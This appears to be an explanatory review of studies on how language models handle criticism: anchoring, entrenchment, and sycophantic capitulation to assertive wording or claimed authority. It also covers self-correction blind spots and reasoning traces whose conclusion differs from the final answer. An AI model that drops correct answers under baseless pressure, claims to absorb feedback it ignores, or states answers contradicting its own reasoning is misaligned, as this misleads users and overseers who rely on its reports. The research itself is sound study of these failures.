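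In the most informative control, the prompt credited the first answer to another language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because it gave that answer itself. However, the control prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. That could have lowered the model's trust in the answer, though the original prompt gave no accuracy for the model itself either.

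This differs from the experiments on inserted reasoning, where whether a model noticed that someone else had written a text had little to do with whether it resisted the text. In those experiments the models had to infer who wrote the text, whereas here the prompt told them. A short answer to a factual question is also much easier to drop than a line of reasoning the model is already following.

### Opposing advice counts for too much

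The same model that clung to its own answers also gave too much weight to advice against them. With two options, Bayes' rule has a simple consequence: a solver should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time, using trials with the first answer hidden:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian solver switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
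|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is guessing, so its advice should have no effect. Gemma still tended to follow the advice unless it was more than 77% sure of its own answer. It nearly always switched when its confidence was below each threshold and nearly always kept its answer when above. Gemma was right to resist criticism more when it was confident, but it needed far too much confidence to keep its answer.

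On average, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule calls for. Suppose a solver is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The solver's odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1 (4 × 0.3 / 0.7), which lowers its confidence by 17 points to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it about 37% sure, and it would change its answer. Supporting advice raised the model's confidence by close to the right amount, 1.095 times what Bayes' rule calls for.

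Part of this asymmetry may come from the confidence scale. A solver at 80% can fall 80 points but rise only 20. If it counted every piece of advice from this adviser twice, an objection would lower its confidence 2.2 times as much as it should, while support would raise it only 1.5 times as much. A solver that overweighted all advice equally would therefore still appear to overweight objections more, though probably by less than Kumaran and colleagues found.

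When the first answer was visible, the two biases pulled in opposite directions. This table shows how far the final confidence in the first answer was above or below the Bayesian value:

| Advice and first answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| No advice, visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Opposing advice, hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
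| Opposing advice, visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the errors almost cancelled out, so a test that used only opposing advice and always showed the model its own answer would have made it look close to rational on average. GPT-4o gave opposing advice much more weight, switching in 83.8% of trials with opposing advice even when its own answer was visible. The reasoning model o1-preview also switched less often when it could see its answer. With opposing advice, it switched in 36.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 81.8% when it was hidden, but OpenAI doesn't reveal the probabilities needed to measure its confidence.

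These results help explain how a single model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's choices well on school maths problems, so the pattern isn't limited to geography. But the advice never contained an argument that the language model could check.

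### Confidence that grows without new evidence

A model can also become overconfident before it receives any criticism. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured the probabilities that three small models gave to each option before reasoning, then compared them with the models' answers afterwards. They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, where strong initial preferences tended to survive the reasoning whether they were right or wrong. When its preference was strong, the model also wrote shorter reasoning and gave fewer reasons against the other options. A critic who responds after such reasoning is arguing against an answer that the model favoured from the start and has since defended in writing.

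Keeping a strong belief isn't irrational in itself, so He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a sign of bias that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They used a property of Bayesian updating: nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change in a belief from the belief itself. If a solver at 70% knew that more thought would usually take it to 75%, it should already be at 75%. Upward and downward changes must balance on average:

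E[change in belief | current belief] = 0

The test fits a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here is an invented example with two solvers and four yes-or-no questions:

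| Initial belief in "yes" | Solver A's change | Solver B's change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

For solver A, each extra 0.1 of initial belief adds 0.01 to the change, so its score is 0.1. Its reasoning moves it further towards whichever side it already favoured. Solver B changes its beliefs more, but the changes don't tend to rise or fall with its initial belief, so its score is zero.

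He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each step from 0 to 1, and its ratings correlated well with those of other models and two people.

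With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These scores are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long trace. Telling models to think critically made almost no difference overall, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction. With debate, none of the forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, but all 18 scores for paper decisions were positive and 11 were significant.

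In forecasting, setups with higher scores also made worse predictions. When the step-by-step score was near zero, models did slightly better than always answering 50%, and at a score of 0.04 they did worse. For paper decisions, He and colleagues didn't find this link, and they attribute its absence to noise in the decisions.

A positive score alone doesn't show which belief was at fault. A model that starts too cautiously and then reaches a justified conclusion would also drift in a predictable direction, which is why the link with accuracy matters. A score of zero doesn't prove good reasoning either, because a solver that ignored every critique would never change its beliefs and would also score zero. The experiments tested models' own reasoning, not their response to new outside evidence, so they show how unjustified confidence can build up but not how strongly it makes a model resist criticism.

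### New evidence against an earlier conclusion

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested that response with logic problems about made-up words. In a simplified example, a model might be told that kitylus are normally atool and that Deraw is a kitylu, and conclude that Deraw is atool. A later message might support this conclusion or identify Deraw as an exception. After each message, the model outputs whether the conclusion still holds, and software computes the correct answer from the rules. Since the words are meaningless and every premise is in the conversation, no background knowledge could justify ignoring an exception.

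The main measure covers only cases where the model had just answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence

The researchers used problems with general rules and exceptions, like the one above, and problems where categories pass properties on to their members:

| Model | Gap on rules and exceptions | Gap on categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
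| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

On rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the messages that defeated its conclusion. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode nearly removed its gap, so some failures came from answering without working through the rules. But GPT-5-mini still had the problem, even though it also reasons before it answers.

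GPT-5-mini often failed to use evidence that it seemed to interpret correctly. When asked what effect a defeating message had on the conclusion, it correctly identified the weakening effect 95.4% of the time, but when asked about the conclusion itself, it answered correctly only 20.3% of the time.

Models' accuracy in judging the effect of a message seems to depend partly on having just considered the conclusion, so it need not mean that they had already recognised the effect when they gave their conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked about the conclusion first and the effect of the message second. When they reversed the order for five other models, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the effect of defeating messages fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, it fell from 80.3% to 41.4%, and the bias gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

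A large gap could also have a simpler cause than sticking to an earlier belief, namely a tendency to answer "yes". The right answer after supporting evidence is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" would have a gap of 1. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test cases where the model has answered "no" and new evidence makes "yes" correct. The design tests both supporting and defeating evidence after a "yes", but after a "no" it tests only messages that should have no effect.

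Whatever its cause, GPT-5.1's result suggests another possible reason for the model's steadiness against the baseless objections in Li, Krishnan and Padman's test. The tasks and settings differ, but a model that seldom revises a "yes" would do well on that test and badly on this one.

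## Do the wording and the stated author of the criticism matter?

Rewording a criticism doesn't make it any more likely to be right, and whether it comes from a user, a reference work or the model itself should matter only if one is more reliable than another. In experiments, rewording often has a large effect, and changing the stated author changes anywhere from almost none to most of a model's answers.

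### The same disagreement in different words

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answer multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. They paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In about half of the pairs the solver was right and the other model was wrong, and in the rest it was the other way round. The researchers then turned the other model's answer into a message from a user, worded in six ways:

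| Message to the solver | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers abandoned | All answers changed to the critic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's full argument and answer | 66.4% | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| The same argument with half of its sentences cut | 51.9% | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| Only the answer, in a formal request to assess it | 31.7% | 16.4% | 24.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
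| A short remark on where the two arguments first differ | 58.8% | 38.1% | 48.6% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 84.5% |

Correct and mistaken critics sent messages in the same form, so these repair and capitulation rates are easier to compare than rates from separate studies of feedback and pressure. With every wording, every model accepted correct objections more often than mistaken ones, but the average margin was only 15 to 22 points.

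Giving reasons made both right and wrong objections more persuasive. Compared with the formal bare answer, a full argument about doubled the repair rate and nearly tripled the capitulation rate. The quality of the argument also made some difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each argument in 319 pairs a score out of 25. When the solver gave way, the critic's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the solver's on average, and when the solver held firm, its own argument scored 2.6 points higher. The gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so quality only loosely predicted whether the solver would give way.

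The most persuasive message, "The answer should be C", contained no reasons and changed 84.5% of answers. The formal message that also contained only an answer changed 24.1%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual, assertive style, but the two messages differ in other ways. The formal one included instructions to assess "the following reasoning", although no reasoning followed, and to take the solver's own earlier analysis into account. A solver that followed these instructions had good reason to keep its answer.

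The two casual messages that name an answer make a cleaner comparison because neither gives a reason. GPT-4.1 abandoned 10.2% of its right answers after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" and 46.6% after "The answer should be C". The firmer wording probably explains much of that gap, although "Are you sure?" also invites the solver to check its work. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned most of its right answers in both cases, 88.9% after the softer message and 97.5% after the firmer one.

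Kim and Khashabi also gave the solver the question and both arguments in a single prompt and asked which answer was more accurate. Seven of the eight models chose the critic's answer less often this way than when a user sent them the same full argument as a reply. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers in conversation and 43.4% when comparing the arguments in one prompt. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 26.8% in conversation and 35.7% in the single prompt.

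Judging the arguments side by side also reduced repairs, from an average of 66.4% to 55.7%, but it reduced capitulations more, from 45.2% to 31.1%. The researchers recommend that users who want to correct a model start a new session and present the disagreement as a comparison. The comparison removes the user's support for one side, puts both arguments in the same message and changes the instructions, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helps.

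### Saying "wrong" and naming an answer

Most of these messages tell the solver it is wrong and offer a replacement answer. Tran separated the two, using the same 200 trivia questions where the four confidence signals had disagreed. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 119 of them correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers abandoned (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
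| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without offering an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Tran traces most of the right answers lost after a correct objection to the scoring method.)

When the user only objected, the solver abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. When the user gave the right answer, the solver corrected most of its errors, and adding "you are wrong" made little difference. Objecting made wrong suggestions less harmful: the solver abandoned 77 right answers when the user only stated a wrong one, but 30 when the user also objected. The solver may compare the two answers when openly challenged but treat a plain statement as new information.

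The pattern didn't depend on the exact phrases. Tran tried 27 everyday paraphrases, and on average the solver repaired errors on 2.6% of all the questions when the message named no answer and on 27.5% when it named the right one. Hedging didn't reduce repairs here, since the solver repaired errors on 29.5% of the questions when the message said "I think it's" followed by the right answer. GPT-4.1 responded much less to a hedged suggestion in Kim and Khashabi's test, so the effect of hedging probably varies between models.

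Other small open models also corrected far more errors when the user named the right answer, but they differed in how well they resisted wrong suggestions. On the 200 trivia questions, Phi-4 corrected 50 errors after correct objections and abandoned 8 right answers after mistaken objections. Llama-3-8B corrected 48 and abandoned 56. A model can therefore accept many correct suggestions without accepting as many wrong ones.

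Supporting evidence was much less effective when it left out the answer. Tran took questions that four models still got wrong when asked to answer again, and showed the models one sentence from documents about the question. The best sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while the best one without it corrected 2% to 12%. When Tran showed sentences without the answer to models that had been right, accuracy fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

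Trivia questions make this result more likely because a model can repair its answer by copying a name. On two other sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B copied the user's answer word for word in 70% to 91% of their repairs, so a repair doesn't show that the model checked anything. Naming the answer still helped more in school maths, where there is more room for rechecking. It repaired 44% of the errors that remained after a first request to try again, compared with 10% for a second request.

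### Claimed expertise, reasons and citations

A critic can also add support to the named answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a ladder of four rebuttals, taken from an earlier benchmark called SycEval:

- A simple rebuttal says "I don't think that's correct" and gives another answer.
- An expertise rebuttal adds that the user is an expert in the field.
- A justification adds two or three sentences of reasons.
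- A citation adds an invented paper, with an author, a journal and an abstract.

GPT-5.5 wrote the supporting material. If the solver was right, the rebuttals argued for a plausible wrong answer, and if it was wrong, they argued for the right one. The support was invented in both cases. The researchers sent each rebuttal as a reply to the solver's answer and also, in a fresh conversation, as a note placed before the question. They drew 500 questions each from school maths and medicine, and these are the results for three finished models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

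| Model | Right answers abandoned, maths | Right answers abandoned, medicine | Wrong answers repaired, maths | Wrong answers repaired, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 25.2% | 80.2% | 48.9% | 85.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.6% | 81.6% | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 24.6% | 71.9% | 62.3% | 84.5% |

The rates combine all four rungs and both positions, so they can't show whether a citation persuades more than a simple assertion, but they do differ by subject. On medical questions, the models accepted mistaken rebuttals almost as often as correct ones. In maths, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 were much more selective, probably because they could redo the calculation, whereas a model without a search tool can't look up an invented medical paper. But being able to check didn't guarantee good judgement, since OLMo 3 abandoned right answers in maths more readily than it corrected wrong ones.

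The medical figures are also less certain. The answers were free text, and another model marked them against a reference answer cut to 600 characters. Some of the recorded changes may therefore reflect how well the marker recognised correct answers.

### An error in the user's message or in the model's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures whether a model corrects an error when nobody has objected to it. The test places the same error in either the user's message or the model's own output. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." When the error is in the user's message, the model replies that the answer is 2. When Tsui writes the error as the start of the model's reply, the model ends its turn without correcting it. The benchmark contains trivial questions like this one, school maths solutions with planted mistakes, and harder maths solutions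 with real mistakes from other models.

Tsui calls the gap between the two positions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when the same error is in its own output. The blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. A score of zero means the error's position made no difference, and a negative score means the model did better with the error in its own output. Dividing by the accuracy for errors in the user's message adjusts for errors the model can't fix in either position.

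A model's blind spot score compares its success rate when a planted error is in its own output with its success rate when the error is in the user's message. The average across 14 open models that answered without a reasoning trace was 64.5%, which doesn't mean that they miss 64.5% of their own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and reasoning models had small or negative ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, solved 91.6% of the school maths problems when the error was in its own output and 88.9% when it was in the user's message, a blind spot of −3%.

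Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own output without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With thinking on, it scored 89.4%. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to find it. One simple explanation is that a reply often ends after "The answer is 3", and "Wait" prompts the model to continue.

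Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the word would change a correct answer. In tests by von Recum and colleagues, adding "Wait" after correct steps did no measurable harm.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In several widely used sets of instructions and model answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples from reasoning models contain dozens of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

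The position of the error also affects a model's internal activity. Tsui recorded the activity at the end of each error in both positions and calculated the average difference. Subtracting this difference from the activity of two small models as they processed errors in their own output led them to correct more of those errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it probably works in a different way.

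Moving text into the user's message helps models much less with mistakes they make naturally than with planted ones. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Real mistakes are harder to spot than a planted "1 + 1 = 3" because they often come from something the model doesn't know.

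The benchmark also can't separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but after an error in its own output, it is already partway through a reply that contains the error. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role and doesn't attribute the effect to authorship.

### A label on the same text

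In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) kept an answer in the same place and changed only the line that named its author. They attributed the answer to the model itself, attributed it to another assistant, or left the author unstated. In one task the model rated the answer's reliability from 1 to 7, and in another it could correct the answer.

Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher when it was labeled as the model's own than when it was labeled as another assistant's. The effect was small but consistent (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). Compared with naming no author, the "own" label raised ratings by about 0.06 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.05.

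The label had no effect on corrections. All 34 versions in that comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels, in more than 1,000 responses per label. The result could change with harder errors, because the labels can't be told apart when every score is perfect.

A second test partly fills this gap by using 60 public reasoning questions on which models did make mistakes. When 18 model versions saw a wrong suggested answer, their final accuracy was 0.11 points higher if the prompt labelled the answer as their own than if it labelled it as another assistant's. The interval ran from −1.25 to 1.45 points, so any real difference is probably small. Two further groups of models also showed no clear difference. The main group still rated answers labelled as its own 0.102 points higher.

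A small change in a model's ratings may not change what it does. Suppose a model replaces any answer it rates below 4. If the "own" label raises a wrong answer's rating from 2.0 to 2.1, the model still replaces it. The label changes the decision only for answers rated very close to 4. Satla and Nagaraj offer two explanations for their results. The label may affect only the number the model reports, or it may affect the model's judgement too weakly to outweigh clear evidence of a mistake. They propose testing answers that are progressively harder to check. If the second explanation is right, the label should matter more as the evidence gets weaker.

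The ownership control by Kumaran and colleagues fits the evidence explanation, since crediting an answer to another model removed Gemma's reluctance to change it. The questions were about latitudes, which the model could hardly work out.

### A verified source or a user who claims expertise

Presenting an answer as coming from an expert or a verified source can have a much larger effect. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added one of two notes to trivia questions, both supporting the same wrong answer. One read "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the answer.

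The verified-source note changed between 45% and 88% of answers that were otherwise correct in seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Qwen3.5-27B. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both that note and the user's. Most of the models followed the source more often than the user, but OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. On 512 questions, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the wrong answer 75% of the time when the source endorsed it and 25% when the user did. The figures for Qwen3.5 were 72% and 52%.

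The wording of the two notes can't fully explain the gap. Kumar and Chopra also tested an identical quoted claim, introduced as coming from either a verified expert source or the user. The source remained 20 to 50 points more persuasive in the three models they tested this way. The source's description also mattered. In all five open models, a tentative suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source changed the most.

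They then looked for separate internal responses to sources and users. They measured how each note changed a model's average activity and removed that pattern while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement by 11 and 42 points, respectively. GPT-OSS showed a similar split, but in OLMo-3.1, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user pattern did.

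Training a model to resist pressure from its users may therefore leave it prone to accepting a mistaken document. Kumar and Chopra also put the endorsement inside a block of retrieved text, and again found that removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the wrong answer. A web page labeled "verified" could have the same influence, even if nobody has checked the label.

Trusting a verified source more than a user can be reasonable, because a reliable source is usually right and may be the best evidence available on a trivia question. The headline rates cover only endorsements of wrong answers, so they don't show how many errors the same trust would correct. The model also saw the note with the question, before answering, so the study doesn't measure how readily a source would make it abandon an answer it had already defended.

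This helps explain why the two studies of labels differ so much. In Satla and Nagaraj's test, the label identified which assistant wrote the answer, which was little evidence of its accuracy, and the models could work through the question. In Kumar and Chopra's study, the answer was labeled as verified, and the model had to rely on memory to judge it.

### Choosing a wording

The best wording for a critic depends on how often the critic is right, since repairs have to make up for capitulations. The average rates from Kim and Khashabi give these estimates of the right answers gained from 100 objections, minus those lost:

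| How the critic presents the disagreement | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C." | +76 | +9 | −25 |
| Full argument in conversation | +55 | +11 | −12 |
| Side-by-side comparison | +47 | +12 | −5 |
| Only the answer, in a formal request | +27 | +8 | −2 |

A firm assertion works best when the critic is nearly always right, but it does the most damage when the critic is often wrong. The side-by-side comparison is safer for someone who doesn't know which side is right, although its advantage is small when the critic is right 50% of the time. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that a solver would respond to every critic as it did to the models in the study.

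A critic who knows the right answer should state it. This advice on phrasing has the firmest support, because Tran found the same pattern across models and question sets. A critic who doesn't know the answer should point to something the solver can check, since a bare "that's wrong" mostly unsettles right answers. The maths and medical results make this second piece of advice plausible but don't test it directly.

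Citing an authority will probably make an objection more persuasive, whether or not the objection is correct. There is much less reason to pretend that someone else wrote the solver's answer, because that label made almost no difference to corrections in the largest test. Only someone who can edit the trace has the option of restyling a correction to sound like the solver's own reasoning, and the effect of the style alone is unknown.

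The wording experiments used models without a separate reasoning trace, or with it switched off, so newer models may respond differently. The blind spot Tsui found nearly disappeared in reasoning models, and training on objections in mixed tones might also reduce the effects of wording. But reasoning doesn't eliminate these effects, since naming a wrong answer was also effective against the reasoning models that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested.

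## Does the reasoning trace show whether criticism was absorbed?

Solvers in Feedback Friction almost always claimed to understand the feedback, even when they then repeated the error. A reasoning trace is not conclusive evidence either, though it seems like better evidence because the model writes it on the way to its answer. The model can correct the disputed step in its trace and still give the old answer. It can also change the step only because the user sounded sure, in which case a wrong objection in the same tone would have had the same effect.

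### How to test for absorption

A solver absorbs a critique when the content of the critique changes its answer or reasoning. A change that any objection would have caused doesn't count. The answer doesn't have to change. In the notebook example with two slips that cancel, a solver that corrects both steps and keeps 408 has absorbed the point about 24 × 10.

Other responses can look similar to absorbing criticism. In verbal agreement, the solver writes a sentence such as "You are right" without changing its reasoning. In a justified rejection, the solver keeps its answer for a reason relevant to the critique, such as having multiplied 24 by 7 again. A rationalisation, like the earlier remark about standard methods, is a reason that would fit equally well whether the critique was right or wrong. A solver can also rationalise obeying a critique, as in "The user is annoyed, so I should change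 my answer."

Four tests help to tell these apart:

1. Remove the critique and just ask the solver to answer again. If it corrects the error equally often, it didn't need the critique.
2. Replace the critique with a wrong one in the same tone, such as "24 × 7 is 148, so the total is 388". A solver that accepts this as readily as the correct version isn't checking what the critic wrote. If it rejects both versions for the same reason, the reason is a rationalisation.
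3. Resample each version many times, because a single corrected answer may be luck.
4. Give the solver a sibling problem in the same conversation, one where the same error would matter. After a correction to 24 × 7, the price of 27 notebooks should come out at 648 dollars and not 638.

Here are invented results for three solvers that have all answered 398, where the correct critique is "24 × 7 is 168, so the total is 408":

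| Solver | Right when only asked again | Right after the correct critique | Answers 388 after the wrong critique | Right on the sibling problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| C | 85% | 90% | 5% | 85% |

Solvers A, B and C are indistinguishable after the correct critique. Solver A uses the critique, solver B copies whatever total the critic names, and solver C would usually have found the mistake without it, but all three could write the same trace. Because the tests need only the solvers' answers, researchers can use them to check how far to trust a trace.

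### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

The clearest sign that a trace can mislead is a trace-answer mismatch, where the trace ends on one answer and the model gives another. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for mismatches under the same kind of baseless pressure as in their earlier consistency test. Each nine-round conversation began with the model's first answer, followed by eight objections. The main solver was Qwen3-32B, with thinking on or off.

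A second copy of Qwen3-32B read each trace and named the option it ended on, or reported that there was no clear conclusion. It saw neither the question nor the correct answer. Comparing its verdict with the solver's answer gives four outcomes:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ends on the right option | The solver withstood the pressure | Mismatch: the solver drops a correct conclusion |
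| Trace ends on a wrong option | Mismatch: the answer is better than the reasoning | The reasoning and the answer both failed |

In one example, the question is where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the right option is C. After "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B works through the options again and ends its trace with "The answer is C." It then tells the user that the correct answer is D.

Li and colleagues took every question that the solver first answered correctly and later got wrong, and looked at the trace from the round where the answer first flipped. With thinking on, that trace was still right in 50.7% of cases on 700 general-knowledge questions. With thinking off, the figure was 12.8%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. The number of flips behind each percentage suggests a different emphasis:

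| Questions | Thinking | First flips | Trace still right | Trace wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 | 70 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.)

On the general-knowledge questions, turning thinking on added about 11 mismatches and removed about 123 flips in which the trace had failed too. Even if mismatches had stayed at 23, their share of all flips would have risen from 13% to 41%, because the other flips had become so rare. Thinking therefore mostly protected the solver by making its reasoning harder to shift.

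Another weakness of the comparison is that a model with thinking off can reason only in its visible reply. If that reply contains little working, the answer has hardly any separate conclusion to contradict. The researchers had Gemma 4 31B reason in its visible reply, and it also produced few mismatches, about 6 in 30 flips across the two sets of questions. GPT-OSS-20B, which has a separate channel for reasoning, produced about 21 in 31, but both counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

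Mismatches were also less common in school maths, at about 8 of Qwen3-32B's 25 flips. The answer there is usually the last line of the calculation, so the two are less likely to differ. In an earlier run with five sizes of Qwen3, the share of flips with a correct trace was higher with thinking on at every size. That run used a fixed order of objections and a different judge, and the 32B model's share was 69% rather than 50.7%, so the exact figure depends on the set-up.

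The researchers had GPT-4o reread 100 of the mismatched traces. GPT-4o named the same option as the first judge in 86 and a different one in only 1. In the other 13 it found no clear conclusion, which almost never happened with traces that led to right answers. Some mismatches therefore come from traces that reach no clear conclusion, and it would be an overstatement to say that the model knew the answer in those cases and gave another.

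### Where the wrong answer comes from

Li and colleagues then measured the probability of each option letter immediately after the trace, where the solver states its answer. In 84% of the 80 mismatches they examined, the correct letter was the most likely next token, with an average probability of 0.82. When they used the solver's own opening words to lead up to the letter, the share was 86%.

This is puzzling, because a model's software draws the next token from exactly these probabilities. The researchers propose that something overrides the correct letter after this point, and note that the damage was concentrated in rounds where the user named a wrong option. But the probabilities depend on all the text so far, including the user's suggestion, so any pull towards the user's letter should already have lowered the probability of the correct one.

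Chance could explain some of the mismatches. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.96 after each of 1,000 correct traces, the average Li and colleagues found when the trace and answer were both right. The software will draw a wrong letter about 40 times, and each of those draws will count as a mismatch even though the correct letter was the most likely. A user who names a wrong option could make such draws more common by lowering the correct letter's probability from 0.96 to 0.82, without overriding the trace's conclusion.

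The opposite mismatch supports the same conclusion. In 197 cases, the trace ended on a wrong option but the solver gave the right answer, and the average probability of the correct letter after those traces was 0.05. Pressure towards a wrong answer can't explain these cases, but luck could, as could further reasoning in the visible reply before the stated answer. Researchers could test these explanations by resampling the reply many times from the end of the same trace. If the measured probabilities are accurate, about 82 replies in 100 should give the right answer after a typical mismatched trace.

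Li and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by rewriting the answer to match the trace whenever the two disagreed, but this lowered accuracy. On the general-knowledge questions, 13% of the rewrites corrected a wrong answer and 56% replaced a right one with a wrong one, lowering final accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The researchers explain that a trace written under pressure contains both the correct option and the user's, so the rewritten answer often uses the wrong one.

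A simpler cause may also be that software without an answer key has to act on every mismatch, including those where the answer is better than the trace. The probability measurements covered 197 mismatches of that kind and 80 where the trace was better. If the remedy were applied to both kinds in the same proportion, even a perfect rewrite would spoil more than twice as many answers as it fixed. An overseer who finds a mismatch has good reason to check the answer, but can't assume that the trace is right.

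### Reasoning that changes along with the answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found that a model's reasoning and its answer almost always matched in whether they accepted a user's wrong claim. They tested five models that reason about pictures, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on clock faces, pathology images, maths figures and photographs that test for stereotypes. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly, and a user then asserted a wrong answer, either with the question or in a follow-up. A panel of models judged separately whether the reasoning and the answer had accepted the claim. The two rates differed by an average of 1.39 points when the claim came with the question and 0.77 points when it came afterwards.

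The studies use different denominators, which explains part of the contrast with Li and colleagues. The 50.7% is a share of only the answers that flipped, and the 34 mismatches behind it came from 700 questions. The judges also had different tasks. Li and colleagues' judge saw only the trace and named the option it ended on. Islam and colleagues' judges saw both the reasoning and the answer, and counted reasoning as sycophantic if it conceded ground to the user's claim. A trace that wavers but ends on the right option could therefore pass in Li and colleagues' study and fail in Islam and colleagues' study.

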